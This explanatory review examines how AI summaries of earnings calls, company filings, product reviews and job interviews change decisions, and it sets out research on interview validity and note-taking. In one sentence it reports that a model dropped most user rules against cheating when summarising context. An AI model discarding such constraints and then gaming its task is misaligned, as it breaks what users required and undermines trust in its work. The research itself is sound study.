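In a more elaborate remedy, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote a summary with that prompt. An AI agent then looked for points on which the summaries differed, searched the source for the relevant passages and chose the summary that overclaimed less. It had to make at least four such checks. The researchers did not let it edit the summaries because in early trials its edits tended to damage the context and make the decisions less faithful.

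For instance, one summary of a call by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin described the Golden Dome missile defence project as a main source of new growth. The other added that nobody could estimate the project's value until the government settled the design and budget, and kept a warning about possible further losses on older programmes. The agent chose the second, more cautious summary. Gemini reached the same neutral verdict from that summary as from the full call, but would have been bullish based on the first.

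The table gives flip rates averaged over the two deciding models.

| What the model read the second time | Calls | Filings |
|---|---|---|
| The source again | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| A plain summary | 24.9% | 31.5% |
| Two models' plain summaries merged into one | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| A summary from the prompt that asks for context | 22.1% | 21.2% |
| The better of two such summaries, after checking the source | 19.9% | 19.5% |

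For filings, the better prompt clearly helped and accounted for most of the improvement. Choosing between summaries lowered the flip rate a little further, but that extra drop was small enough to be chance. The evidence for calls is weaker. The prompt's improvement could be chance, and the full procedure reliably beat plain summaries with Gemini as the reader but not with Claude. Even with the best remedy, about one decision in five flipped, roughly three times the rereading rate.

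The full procedure cost about three cents per filing, compared with two for a plain summary, so an employer could afford it for every interview. The employer would have to tell the summariser what the job requires, much as the researchers told theirs about the investment decision. Such instructions won't work equally well with every model. In a separate test in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the prompt explicitly asked the model to keep the user's constraints in the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped an average of 2.73 of three rules against cheating per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

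Checking rival summaries can also miss omissions they share. The agent investigates points on which the summaries differ, so if both leave out Dana's caveat about the text reminders, the agent has no reason to look for it. Having a model check each summary against the transcript may not solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested such checks on AI notes of medical consultations and found that the judges were better at verifying what a note contained than at noticing what was missing.

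### Whether the decision from the source was right

A flip shows that the summary changed the decision, but the new decision could be better. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* also reports a test of its method in a commercial forecasting product, where predictions could be compared with actual share returns. The test measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of companies, which is similar to validity in hiring. Compared with using the full source, the correlation was 8.3% higher with summaries chosen by the agent and about 12.5% lower with plain summaries. Plain summaries therefore made the forecasts worse, but some of the changes caused by the chosen summaries were probably improvements. The study reports only relative changes, over three quarters, so it is hard to tell how large or stable the gain is.

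A model might decide better from a summary than from the full text, because models don't always use what they read. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) placed the same piece of information in company filings of different lengths. The longer the filing, the less the information affected the model's investment judgement, even though the model could still find it when asked. At 128,000 tokens, the information had only 12% of the influence it had in a short text. Making the model answer a question about it before deciding raised that to 67%. The model's own notes did not help, because they left the information out in all 12 filings the researchers checked. A summary can thus help a model use a fact it would otherwise neglect, but only if the summary includes it. Job interviews are much shorter than 128,000 tokens, so neglect should be less of a problem there.

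Models also did better with less text in a medical study. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two kinds of heart valve replacement for 80 patients and compared the answers with a specialist team's decisions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With treatment guidelines in the prompt, the best model scored 0.40 on the full medical reports, while the best score on short case summaries was 0.63. However, physicians wrote those summaries by filling in a template based on the specialist team's own form, so the models received exactly the facts that the team considered important. An AI notetaker would have to select those facts itself.

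*DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recognise a known diagnosis, heart failure, from hospital admission notes averaging 412 words or from AI summaries of those notes. It measured the chance that a model would rank a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it. That chance averaged 94% with the full notes, 93% with 262-word summaries and 90% with 87-word summaries. The shortest summaries cut almost four-fifths of the text and lost four points, a much better result than the flip rates for calls and filings would suggest.

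Three things made this test easier. The researchers trained a separate model on each kind of summary, so each model learned to use whatever its summaries kept. Signs of heart failure also tend to appear in several parts of a note, such as the medical history and the list of drugs, whereas Dana mentions the text reminders only once. And a ranking score can stay high even when many patients near the borderline change places. The shortest summaries got the best marks for factual accuracy from an AI judge but gave the worst predictions, so even here an accuracy score would have been a poor guide to choosing a summary.

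Hsu and Tan had earlier shown that a summary can support a decision much better when its content is chosen for that decision. Their model predicted a restaurant's later Yelp rating from its first ten reviews. The average squared error was 0.135 with all ten reviews, 0.136 with sentences chosen to preserve the model's prediction, and about 0.48–0.50 with short summaries from ordinary summarisers, which did no better than random sentences. The chosen sentences came to about 50 tokens, compared with some 1,600 for the full reviews. But to choose them, Hsu and Tan needed a model trained on thousands of restaurants whose later ratings they already knew. Few employers have thousands of recorded interviews for the same job and performance data for everyone they hired, and none has performance data for the people they rejected.

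### What carries over to job interviews

In hiring, the closest work to this design is a simulation that swaps names to look for differences between groups of candidates. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used real interviews, though not for jobs. An AI interviewed 46 adults for an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. Models tried to predict those answers from the interviews. The researchers audited the transcripts and found that the interviews had revealed people's personalities but little about how they would decide. A summary of such a transcript would have little useful evidence to lose, so a low flip rate wouldn't show that the summary was good. The same would be true for a job interview with poor questions.

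The earnings calls at least contained information that bore on the decision, and they were roughly as long as an interview. The prompt that asked for context limited summaries to 250 words, about 4.2% of the source, which implies sources of around 6,000 words. A 45-minute interview might have about that many, so a half-page summary of it would be an equally severe cut, of more than 95%. A smaller test on 150 documents allowed up to 40 bullets. The probabilities moved closer to those from the source, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate. A full-page summary may therefore be safer than a half-page one but still change some decisions.

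The labels match hiring less well, because the models judged each company separately as bearish, neutral or bullish, while an employer usually compares candidates for one job. The flip rate could overstate the harm to a hiring decision if a summariser shifted every candidate's label but not the ranking. It could also understate the harm, because two close candidates may change places without either one's label changing. The experiment is closer to inviting everyone above a pass mark to a second interview than to choosing one candidate.

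The deciding models also had no other information and were instructed to ignore any prior knowledge of the company or its share price. A hiring manager usually has a résumé, perhaps a work sample, and often a chance to meet the candidate. This evidence should reduce the effect of a bad summary on the final choice, though it can't help a candidate the manager rejects before the next stage.

These experiments apply most directly where software also reads the summaries, for example to score candidates or draw up a shortlist. Errors can then pass from one model to the next. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added an unconfirmed diagnosis to hospital records and had another model summarise each patient's stay. The main model they tested repeated the diagnosis in about 25% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's illness, and in 16%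 when it was not. The model almost always still described the diagnosis as only a possibility, but standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and considered 14 of the added diagnoses to be real errors. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Similarly, if software condensed several interview summaries into a shortlist, Dana's imaginary team of six could be repeated there.

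## Experiments in which people decide from the summary

Hiring managers may react to a summary differently from language models because they can skim, notice that something sounds odd, or fill gaps from experience. Experiments with human readers are scarcer than experiments with models, and no published one seems to use job interviews. In the most direct test, at the University of California San Diego, people said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the review itself. The researchers chose summaries that made a review sound better than it was, so a typical summary would probably have influenced people much less.

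### How often the summaries changed the tone

Before testing people, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often summaries change a text's framing. Six language models summarised 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A seventh model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed, which happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged over all the models and both kinds of text.

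They also checked whether summaries favoured the opening of the source. They split each source into thirds and scored how similar the summary was to each third, with 1 meaning the same content. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 above its score for the middle third, which happened in 10.12% of cases.

The rates for individual models come from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and from Alessa and colleagues' replies to reviewers. These rates average to the final figures.

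| Model | Tone changed: interviews | Tone changed: reviews | Opening favoured: interviews | Opening favoured: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% | 26.5% | 17.6% | 23.7% |

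The first four models changed the tone of between a fifth and a quarter of the broadcast interviews. Qwen and Gemma, newer models that the researchers added later at a reviewer's request, changed the tone of more than 40%. None of the six was among the strongest models even in 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how a good notetaker performs now, but it gives no reason to assume that newer models keep the tone better.

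Most of the changes were small. In the interviews, the first four models turned a negative source neutral in 9–13% of cases and a neutral one negative in 7–9%, while reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1%. In the reviews, most changes were towards neutral, and the most common was from positive to neutral. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the models as tending to lean positive, which doesn't fit these figures. A summariser that shifts everything towards neutral would make strong and weak candidates look more alike.

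Labelling errors may explain some of the changes, and the published rates aren't adjusted for them. On 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, at least one label in a pair would be wrong about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92²), which is close to the rate of change for reviews in three of the models. Labelling errors probably explain less than that, because they are probably not independent and a star rating doesn't always fit the text beside it.

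Some changes of label may also not be faults. In one of the paper's examples, a review of a Samsung tablet begins with praise, then complains of poor storage and a weak battery, and ends with the buyer returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary is still unlikely to mislead a shopper, because it mentions the customisation and the apps, lists the drawbacks and reports the return. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they had not shown whether models change the tone more than people do.

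The measure of how closely a summary resembles the opening is even weaker. Alessa and colleagues call its 0.05 cut-off a simple heuristic, and the measure leaves out the final third of the source. Broadcasters tend to announce the subject at the start, so a good summary of a broadcast should resemble its opening. But a job interview often starts with small talk or a walk through the résumé, and a summary that relied on those would be worse.

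### What the 70 readers chose

The researchers recruited 70 people online and had them read either original reviews or AI summaries. According to ScienceBlog, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same household product, such as a water filter, an electric kettle or a video doorbell. The summaries had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Readers of those summaries chose the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for readers of the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

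The paper's abstract and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* both mistakenly describe the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy. People chose to buy the product about 52% of the time after reading the original review and 84% of the time after reading the summary, a difference of 32 percentage points (31.4 from the unrounded figures). A 32% increase would have raised the rate from 52% to about 69%. The actual relative increase was about 60%.

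The gap is probably real. The researchers report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which would all but rule out chance if every choice were independent. But if the two groups were equal in size, that value implies roughly 700 choices, or ten for each of the 70 people, and choices by the same person are not independent. Even if each person had counted only once, a gap this size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

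It is harder to say why the effect was so large. Summary readers were willing to pay only 4.5% more for the same product. But the originals had left people almost evenly split, and when people are that divided, a modest change in how much they value a product can change most of their choices. Hiring decisions can also be close, as with Dana's imaginary lead of 4.1 to 3.9.

The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing, so the 32 points are not an average effect of AI summaries. In the earlier version's figures, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If those raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average effect would be about 1.3 points. The true average could be higher or lower, since other summaries would push some readers towards a product and others away from it. Even if the average were close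 to zero, summaries could change many decisions. In hiring, for example, they could help half the candidates and hurt the other half.

The reported comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a summary's more positive tone from the effect of its readability. A summary is shorter and smoother than the review it replaces, and some readers may prefer a product whose description is easy to read. A third group, given equally short summaries that kept the original tone, would help distinguish the two effects.

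Nobody in the experiment spent money. Alessa told the university that the effect could be much more extreme when the stakes are high, and gave Live Science the example of summaries of students' profiles in school admissions. That is possible, but people choosing a colleague may also read more carefully than people choosing a product in a survey, and the experiment can't show whether the effect would be larger or smaller for them.

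### Which of the 18 remedies worked

The same study tried 18 ways of making models more reliable, including changes to the prompt, the order of the text and how the model picks its words. The table, from the earlier version, gives the results of five of these methods for Llama 3 8B on product reviews. Coverage is the average similarity between the summary and each third of the source.

| Remedy | Coverage | Tone changed | Opening favoured |
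|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarise each third separately, then join the parts | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness to keep the wording equally unpredictable | 0.902 | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.891 | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and keep the tone | 0.889 | 15.2% | 22.9% |

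All five raised coverage, and summarising the thirds separately raised it most. None improved the tone much. On reviews, making negative words less likely worked best, but the drop was only from 14.5% to 13.6%, or nine reviews in a thousand, which could easily be chance. That method would also suit interview files poorly, because the model would tone down real concerns about a candidate along with invented ones. For Llama 3 8B on broadcast interviews, telling the model to be unbiased worked best, but the drop was only from 21.9% to 21.0%.

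All five remedies also made summaries favour the opening more often, at least on the study's measure. Even the method that gives each third of the text almost exactly the same space did so, which suggests that the measure picks up something other than neglect of the middle. With Phi-3, adjusting the randomness did lower the score, by 1.2 points, but no other remedy lowered it.

The clearest success was on a different task, checking whether news reports were true. The researchers asked models about pairs of statements, one true and one with the facts negated, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both correctly. When the model also had to say how confident it was, Phi-3's score on recent news rose from 8% to 29% and Llama 3.2 3B's from 15% to 23%, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 21% to 19%. The 60% hallucination rate that press reports attached to the review summaries also comes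 from this task, so it doesn't measure how often summaries contain invented facts.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* includes a prompt that asks the model to keep the context. That prompt would be more useful to an employer, though nobody seems to have tested it with human readers.

### When the software recommends a candidate

In a 2025 University of Washington experiment on hiring, participants saw recommendations instead of summaries. Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to pick candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants got a description and five résumés, and chose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The résumés signalled race through names and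 affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union.

Everyone did this four times, the first time without AI advice. In the other rounds, the supposed AI recommended one candidate of each race, recommended only candidates of one race, or favoured one race about as strongly as real models had in the team's earlier tests. The researchers scripted the recommendations to control the bias exactly.

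Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they tended to favour the same race as the AI. They followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences.

These participants could check the recommendations against the résumés and overrule them. A summary usually replaces the evidence and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. People might therefore follow a summary less readily than a recommendation, but they would also find it harder to notice a slant.

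The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about summaries. The result for moderate bias is more relevant. Participants who could easily have checked the advice still adopted a bias that wasn't obvious, and the slant in a summary is rarely obvious either. A manager who reads five files would struggle to see a pattern that only emerges over hundreds. However, the four real contenders were equally qualified, which made the AI's advice easy to accept. The experiment can't show whether participants would have followed it if it had favored a clearly worse candidate.

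AI text can also improve people's judgement. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through four scenarios, each designed to trigger a well-known mistake, such as anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number one sees) or outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it). Some participants had no AI, some could click for advice, some saw advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI reduced some of these mistakes, depending on its design and the type of mistake. The study tested advice, so it doesn't show that summaries help, but a summary could plausibly work in a similar way if it left out an irrelevant number, such as a candidate's current salary, that would anchor the manager's judgement.

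### The experiment that would test hiring

None of these studies gave hiring managers the same job interviews in different forms and compared their choices. The carers Meers and colleagues surveyed only judged whether a process in a story was fair. *Better Together* (2025) describes a trial that randomises whether recruiters see a report on a candidate's AI interview. Recruiters without the report have only the résumé and a score based on it, so the trial can show what the report adds to those, but not whether it leaves out anything important from the interview.

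The missing experiment could start with 60 structured interviews for one job, grouped into 12 shortlists of five. It would be best to interview people who already do the job, because the employer would then have performance ratings for all of them, including those whom the managers would turn down. The drawback is that current employees have already passed one selection and may differ less than applicants do. Each interview would produce three records:

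- the *source*, a transcript that somebody has corrected against the audio
- the interviewer's own notes
- an AI summary from a commercial notetaker on its usual settings, with the errors of its own automatic transcript left in

Interviewers might take fewer notes if they know software is running. To prevent this, the researchers could truthfully tell them that the recording is only for research and that some managers will rely entirely on the interviewers' notes.

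Researchers would then randomly assign each hiring manager to one kind of record. Each manager would read four shortlists, rate every candidate on the employer's scale and choose one candidate from each list. No manager would see the same candidate twice, so nobody's memory of a transcript could affect how they read its summary. This also means that researchers couldn't observe whether the kind of record changed any single manager's decision, so they would have to compare groups.

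Managers who read identical transcripts will also disagree with one another, so the experiment needs a baseline equivalent to the rereading rate. A separate panel could first read the transcripts and choose a favourite from each shortlist. The panel has to be separate because managers whose own votes had picked the favourite would seem to agree with it more than they really do. Suppose 60% of the managers in the source group choose the panel's favourite, compared with 50% in the summary group and 45% in the notes group. Summarising would have changed at least ten choices in a hundred, but the notes would have changed more, and the employer would be better off with the software.

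The researchers would need about 385 choices for each kind of record to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%. With three kinds of record and four choices per manager, that comes to about 290 managers, and somewhat more in practice because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The study would be large but possible, at about half the size of the Washington experiment.

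The experiment must use whatever summaries the software produces. If the researchers selected bad ones, as the San Diego team did on purpose, they would learn how much damage a bad summary can do but not how much summaries do on average. A smaller second experiment could measure the damage a bad summary can do by planting errors. Some managers would read an accurate summary of Dana's interview. Others would read the same summary with the invented team of six added, the text reminders left out, or "recognises" changed to "admits". This would show which kind of error changes the most decisions, so an employer would know what to check for first.

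To test whether the changed choices were worse, the researchers could correlate the managers' scores with performance ratings, separately for each kind of record. If scores based on summaries predicted performance as well as scores based on transcripts, the summaries would have changed decisions without making them worse overall. With only 60 employees, these correlations would be imprecise, so this part of the study would need many more interviews or several employers.

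*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends further measures for experiments on AI advice that would also suit this one, including decision time, how often reviewers correct the system, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether reviewers rely on it more for some groups of candidates than for others. The review also proposes comparing bare AI predictions with predictions that come with linked evidence. The equivalent here would be a fourth group whose summaries link each statement to the passage it came from. Links would help managers catch the team of six if they clicked on them, but a fact that the summary omits has no link.

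Reading time may matter more than any of this. A 45-minute interview runs to about 6,000 words, which takes some 25 minutes to read, so a shortlist of five would take about two hours. Few managers would spend that long outside an experiment. The researchers should therefore give half of each group unlimited time and the other half five minutes per candidate. Under that limit, managers could well decide better from the summary than from the transcript, because at normal speed they would read only a fifth of the transcript.

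## What research on job interviews says about notes and ratings

Even a hiring manager who watches every interview in full will often choose the wrong person. Recent estimates put the validity of interview ratings (their correlation with later job performance) at about 0.42 for structured interviews, which use set questions and a fixed rating scale, and about 0.19 for unstructured ones. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two random applicants would be the better performer about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An AI summary could lose part of the structured interview's modest advantage over chance, and it could also undo the structure that produces most of that advantage.

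### How researchers estimate validity

Researchers start with the raw correlation between interview ratings and supervisors' later ratings of the same people. This correlation understates validity, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. It is also too low because only hired applicants have performance ratings, and they usually differ less than the whole applicant group did, a problem called range restriction. Researchers correct for unreliable ratings by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the agreement between supervisors. With agreement of 0.60, this raises the validity estimate by 29%.

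Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research and put the correlation between interview ratings and job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Both figures came from a 1994 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by McDaniel and colleagues. Statistical corrections accounted for almost half of each figure.

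| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for unreliable performance ratings | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Corrected for range restriction as well | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, kept the first correction but rejected most of the second. McDaniel and colleagues knew the amount of range restriction in only 14 of 245 studies and applied the average from those 14 to all 245. Many of the other studies probably interviewed current employees hired by another method. Hiring by another method barely narrows the range of interview ratings. Even if the two methods correlated at 0.5 and the employer hired one applicant in five, the ratings would vary at least 90% as much as they would among all applicants.

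Sackett and colleagues therefore used 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones from the 1994 data. They calculated 0.45 and 0.18 from a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues, in which 74% of the studies tested current employees. The averages of the two sources, weighted by sample size, were 0.42 and 0.19. Structured interviews ranked first among the selection methods they listed, ahead of cognitive ability tests at 0.31.

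Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the advice to leave studies of current employees uncorrected. Sackett and colleagues expect that such a correction would generally be below 10%, and adding 10% to the whole estimate would raise it only from 0.42 to 0.46. The dispute matters less for summaries than for choosing between selection methods, because if a summary reduces an interview's validity by 15%, the proportional loss is the same whether the starting validity is 0.42 or 0.51.

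### Which parts of structure survive a summary

Structure seems to help by keeping irrelevant impressions and faulty memories out of the ratings. *The Contributions of Job Relevance, Timing, and Rating Scale* (Wiesner, 1992) tested this with 90 social work students, who each watched one of three videotaped interviews with recently hired welfare caseworkers. The study compared the students' ratings with those from the caseworkers' supervisors. The average correlation was 0.52 for questions about how the caseworker had handled real situations and 0.03 for stock questions such as "What are your weaknesses?" It was 0.62 for students who rated each answer as they heard it and 0.34 for those who took notes and rated afterwards. A scoring guide with sample answers raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.76.

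With only three interviewees, these correlations mostly show whether the students put three people in the right order. Wiesner advises paying attention to which conditions did better, not to the exact values. The timing result is still a warning for managers who rate candidates from an AI summary, because they also rate afterwards from a condensed record. It also suggests that if the notetaker frees the interviewer from writing, she would do better to rate each answer on the spot and keep the summary as a backup.

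In *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Multidimensional Degree of Structure and the Validity of the Employment Interview*, Huffcutt (1992) found that interviews were more valid when employers standardised the questions and combined the ratings by a rule instead of by judgement. Ratings on several specified criteria worked better than one overall rating or a separate rating for every answer. Having the same interviewer or panel see every applicant also helped. An AI summary could affect each of these features differently.

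A summary can show that the interviewer never asked about something. In *Job Interviews Aren't Focusing on AI Skills. They Should* (2026), Fuller, Sesser and Leeds analysed 23,000 interview transcripts and found that interviewers often strayed from the skills the employer had listed and kept returning to the same topics. If the recruiter never asks Dana about managing a budget, a summary organised by question would have a blank under that heading. A free-form paragraph about her booking project wouldn't show the gap, and the hiring manager might assume that the recruiter had covered everything.

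Separate ratings are also easier to make from a summary organised by question or by skill. If a paragraph opens with "experienced, personable operations lead", the manager gets an overall impression before she reads any evidence, and she may rate every skill to match it. Headings may not fully prevent this, because language models can also carry an overall impression from one answer to the next. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to questions about four skills and to one neutral question. A model's scores for the different skills correlated substantially with one another and even with its score for the neutral answer, so something general, perhaps writing style, was affecting all of them. That model was scoring answers, but one that writes summaries could similarly describe a fluent candidate favourably under every heading.

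Many employers also ask panel members to rate candidates before discussing them, so that one person's opinion doesn't sway the rest. If the members all read the same AI summary first, their ratings are no longer independent, even if they never speak to each other. Hiding the summary until everyone has submitted ratings would solve this for people who attended the interview. People who weren't there would have to rate from the recording or transcript instead.

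The last feature, combining scores by a rule, doesn't need a summary, because the employer can average the ratings for the different skills. A summary that ends with an overall recommendation makes it tempting to ignore that average, so the employer should probably switch the recommendation off.

### What interviewers' notes contribute

Interview notes give a manager who wasn't in the room something to read. Taking them may also make the interviewer a better judge by forcing her to listen, though there is stronger evidence that note-taking improves memory than that it improves judgement. An AI notetaker can supply the written record, but it doesn't replace the benefit of taking notes oneself.

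Houdek Middendorf and Hoff Macan (2002), in *Note-Taking in the Employment Interview*, showed people videotaped interviews and studied how their note-taking style and a chance to review their notes affected their recall and decisions. Fischer and Breaugh (2021), in *An Investigation of Interviewer Note Taking in the Field*, report that participants in that study who took notes remembered more of what the applicant had said. But an interviewer may remember an answer perfectly and still misjudge what it shows about the candidate.

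Fischer and Breaugh also describe two earlier findings on accuracy. In 1999, Huffcutt and Woehr found that interview ratings predicted performance better in studies where the interviewers took notes, but those interviewers may also have used more structure in other ways. In a 2002 experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo, students who took more notes on videotaped interviews seemed more attentive and made more accurate predictions. Here too, the notes may not be the cause, since attentive students would probably judge better even without taking notes. In 1998, Burnett and colleagues urged researchers to examine different aspects of interviewers' notes, but few have done so with real interviewers.

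Fischer and Breaugh studied 247 administrative assistants hired by an American financial services firm. The firm's hiring process resembled Dana's. A recruiter interviewed each applicant by phone for 20–30 minutes, rated five competencies and took notes. The recruiter then sent the ratings and notes to an investment adviser, who had not been on the call and who decided whom to interview again and whom to hire. For the study, two doctoral students counted the notes and rated their detail. The advisers rated the assistants' performance six months after hiring.

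In Fischer and Breaugh's study, recruiters wrote an average of 14 notes per candidate. After adjusting for each recruiter's habits, candidates with more notes (coefficient of 0.12) or more detailed notes (0.18) got slightly higher interview ratings. Those ratings weakly predicted performance, at 0.15. The indirect effect of notes on performance, through ratings, was tiny, at 0.02 for the number of notes and 0.03 for their detail, but Fischer and Breaugh conclude that note-taking is worthwhile because it requires almost no resources. They acknowledge that recruiters may have written more about candidates they already liked. Every interview in the study had notes, so it can't show whether taking them made the ratings more accurate.

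The notes depended heavily on who wrote them, and this result is more useful for judging AI summaries. About three-quarters of the variation in the number of notes was between recruiters, not between candidates. The researchers had to exclude one recruiter who had given the middle score in 94% of ratings and took fewer and less detailed notes. An adviser comparing two files at this firm was therefore partly comparing the recruiters who took the notes. AI summaries from a single product would at least have a similar length and format for everyone.

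Software can replace an interviewer's notes more easily than her attention. Solihull's social workers reportedly concentrated better once they stopped writing, but an interviewer who listens better when she takes notes may judge candidates less well if software writes the notes, even if the notes themselves improve. Rating answers during the interview could help, since that also requires attention.

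### Ratings made from transcripts

A transcript leaves out the candidate's voice and appearance, and so does a summary written from it. Studies of ratings made from transcripts therefore show what a manager might lose before any summarising begins. Most recent studies use language models as raters and test whether their ratings agree with people's.

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts and a model rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Agreement between two experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.45 and 0.64, and the model agreed with the experts about as well. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) found higher agreement for excerpts from research interviews. Agreement with the median human rating, measured on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The people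 in these studies were not applying for jobs.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) is closer to hiring, but had no human ratings for comparison. Nine models rated ten sample answers from a popular interview preparation guide, up to 50 times each. Of the 4,600 ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire" and none was "No Hire". The models' consistency across repeated ratings ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro, where 1 is perfect.

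Those results probably make the models look worse than they are. All ten answers were meant to be good examples, so the models had no reason to use the whole scale. The consistency measure also falls when the answers are similar in quality. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.34, although its average rating hardly changed from one answer to the next. The differences between models are more worrying. GPT-5.4-mini always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning Hire", while GPT-5.4-pro always rated them "Leaning No Hire".

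*Towards Smarter Hiring* (Maity, Deroy and Sarkar, 2025) compared older models with three HR managers on a simpler task, scoring 3,890 transcribed answers from mock interviews. GPT-4 Turbo gave scores similar to the managers' but often failed to identify specific errors. The answers averaged only about 70 words, and the raters judged qualities such as fluency, politeness and grammar, so the study provides little evidence about choosing a good employee.

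Agreement with human raters is also a weak test of whether ratings are right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* makes this point about recruitment software in general. Two raters can agree because they both overvalue a confident answer. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues tested models that scored only the text of real applicants' recorded video interviews. Four of the five researchers worked for HireVue, an interview software company. The models' scores correlated 0.66 with human ratings but 0.24 with job performance, averaged over five organisations.

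That 0.24 is a raw correlation, so it should be compared with the raw correlations for structured interviews, which were 0.28 in the 1994 meta-analysis and 0.36 in the 2014 one. Correcting it for unreliable performance ratings, using the same reliability of 0.60 as Sackett and colleagues, would give about 0.31. The correlation shows that ratings from text alone can predict performance. Its being lower than the interview figures doesn't prove that the models missed anything, because the jobs and employers differed.

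Studies in which people rated transcripts are much older. Thakur (1996), in *The validity of situational interview ratings*, used interviews with three people whom a Californian school district later employed as cafeteria managers. Each of 80 raters watched one interview, listened to another and read a transcript of the third. Motowidlo and Burnett (1995), in *Aural and Visual Sources of Validity in Structured Employment Interviews*, recorded interviews with 40 managers from utility companies and had 194 students watch them with sound, watch them without sound, or only listen. The table gives the correlations with job performance ratings.

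| | Picture and sound | Sound only | Picture only | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur, 3 interviewees | 0.48 | 0.16 | not tested | 0.04 |
| Motowidlo and Burnett, 40 interviewees | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | not tested |

The transcript ratings predicted almost nothing, although Thakur had expected transcripts to do best because they remove distractions. Scoring guides with sample answers raised the correlation only to 0.12. But the study had only three interviewees, so one strong employee whose answers looked poor on paper could have produced the whole result. Thakur also had to drop one question because of a severe transcription error. The other study is better evidence because it had 40 interviewees. Removing the picture there lowered the correlation by only 0.03.

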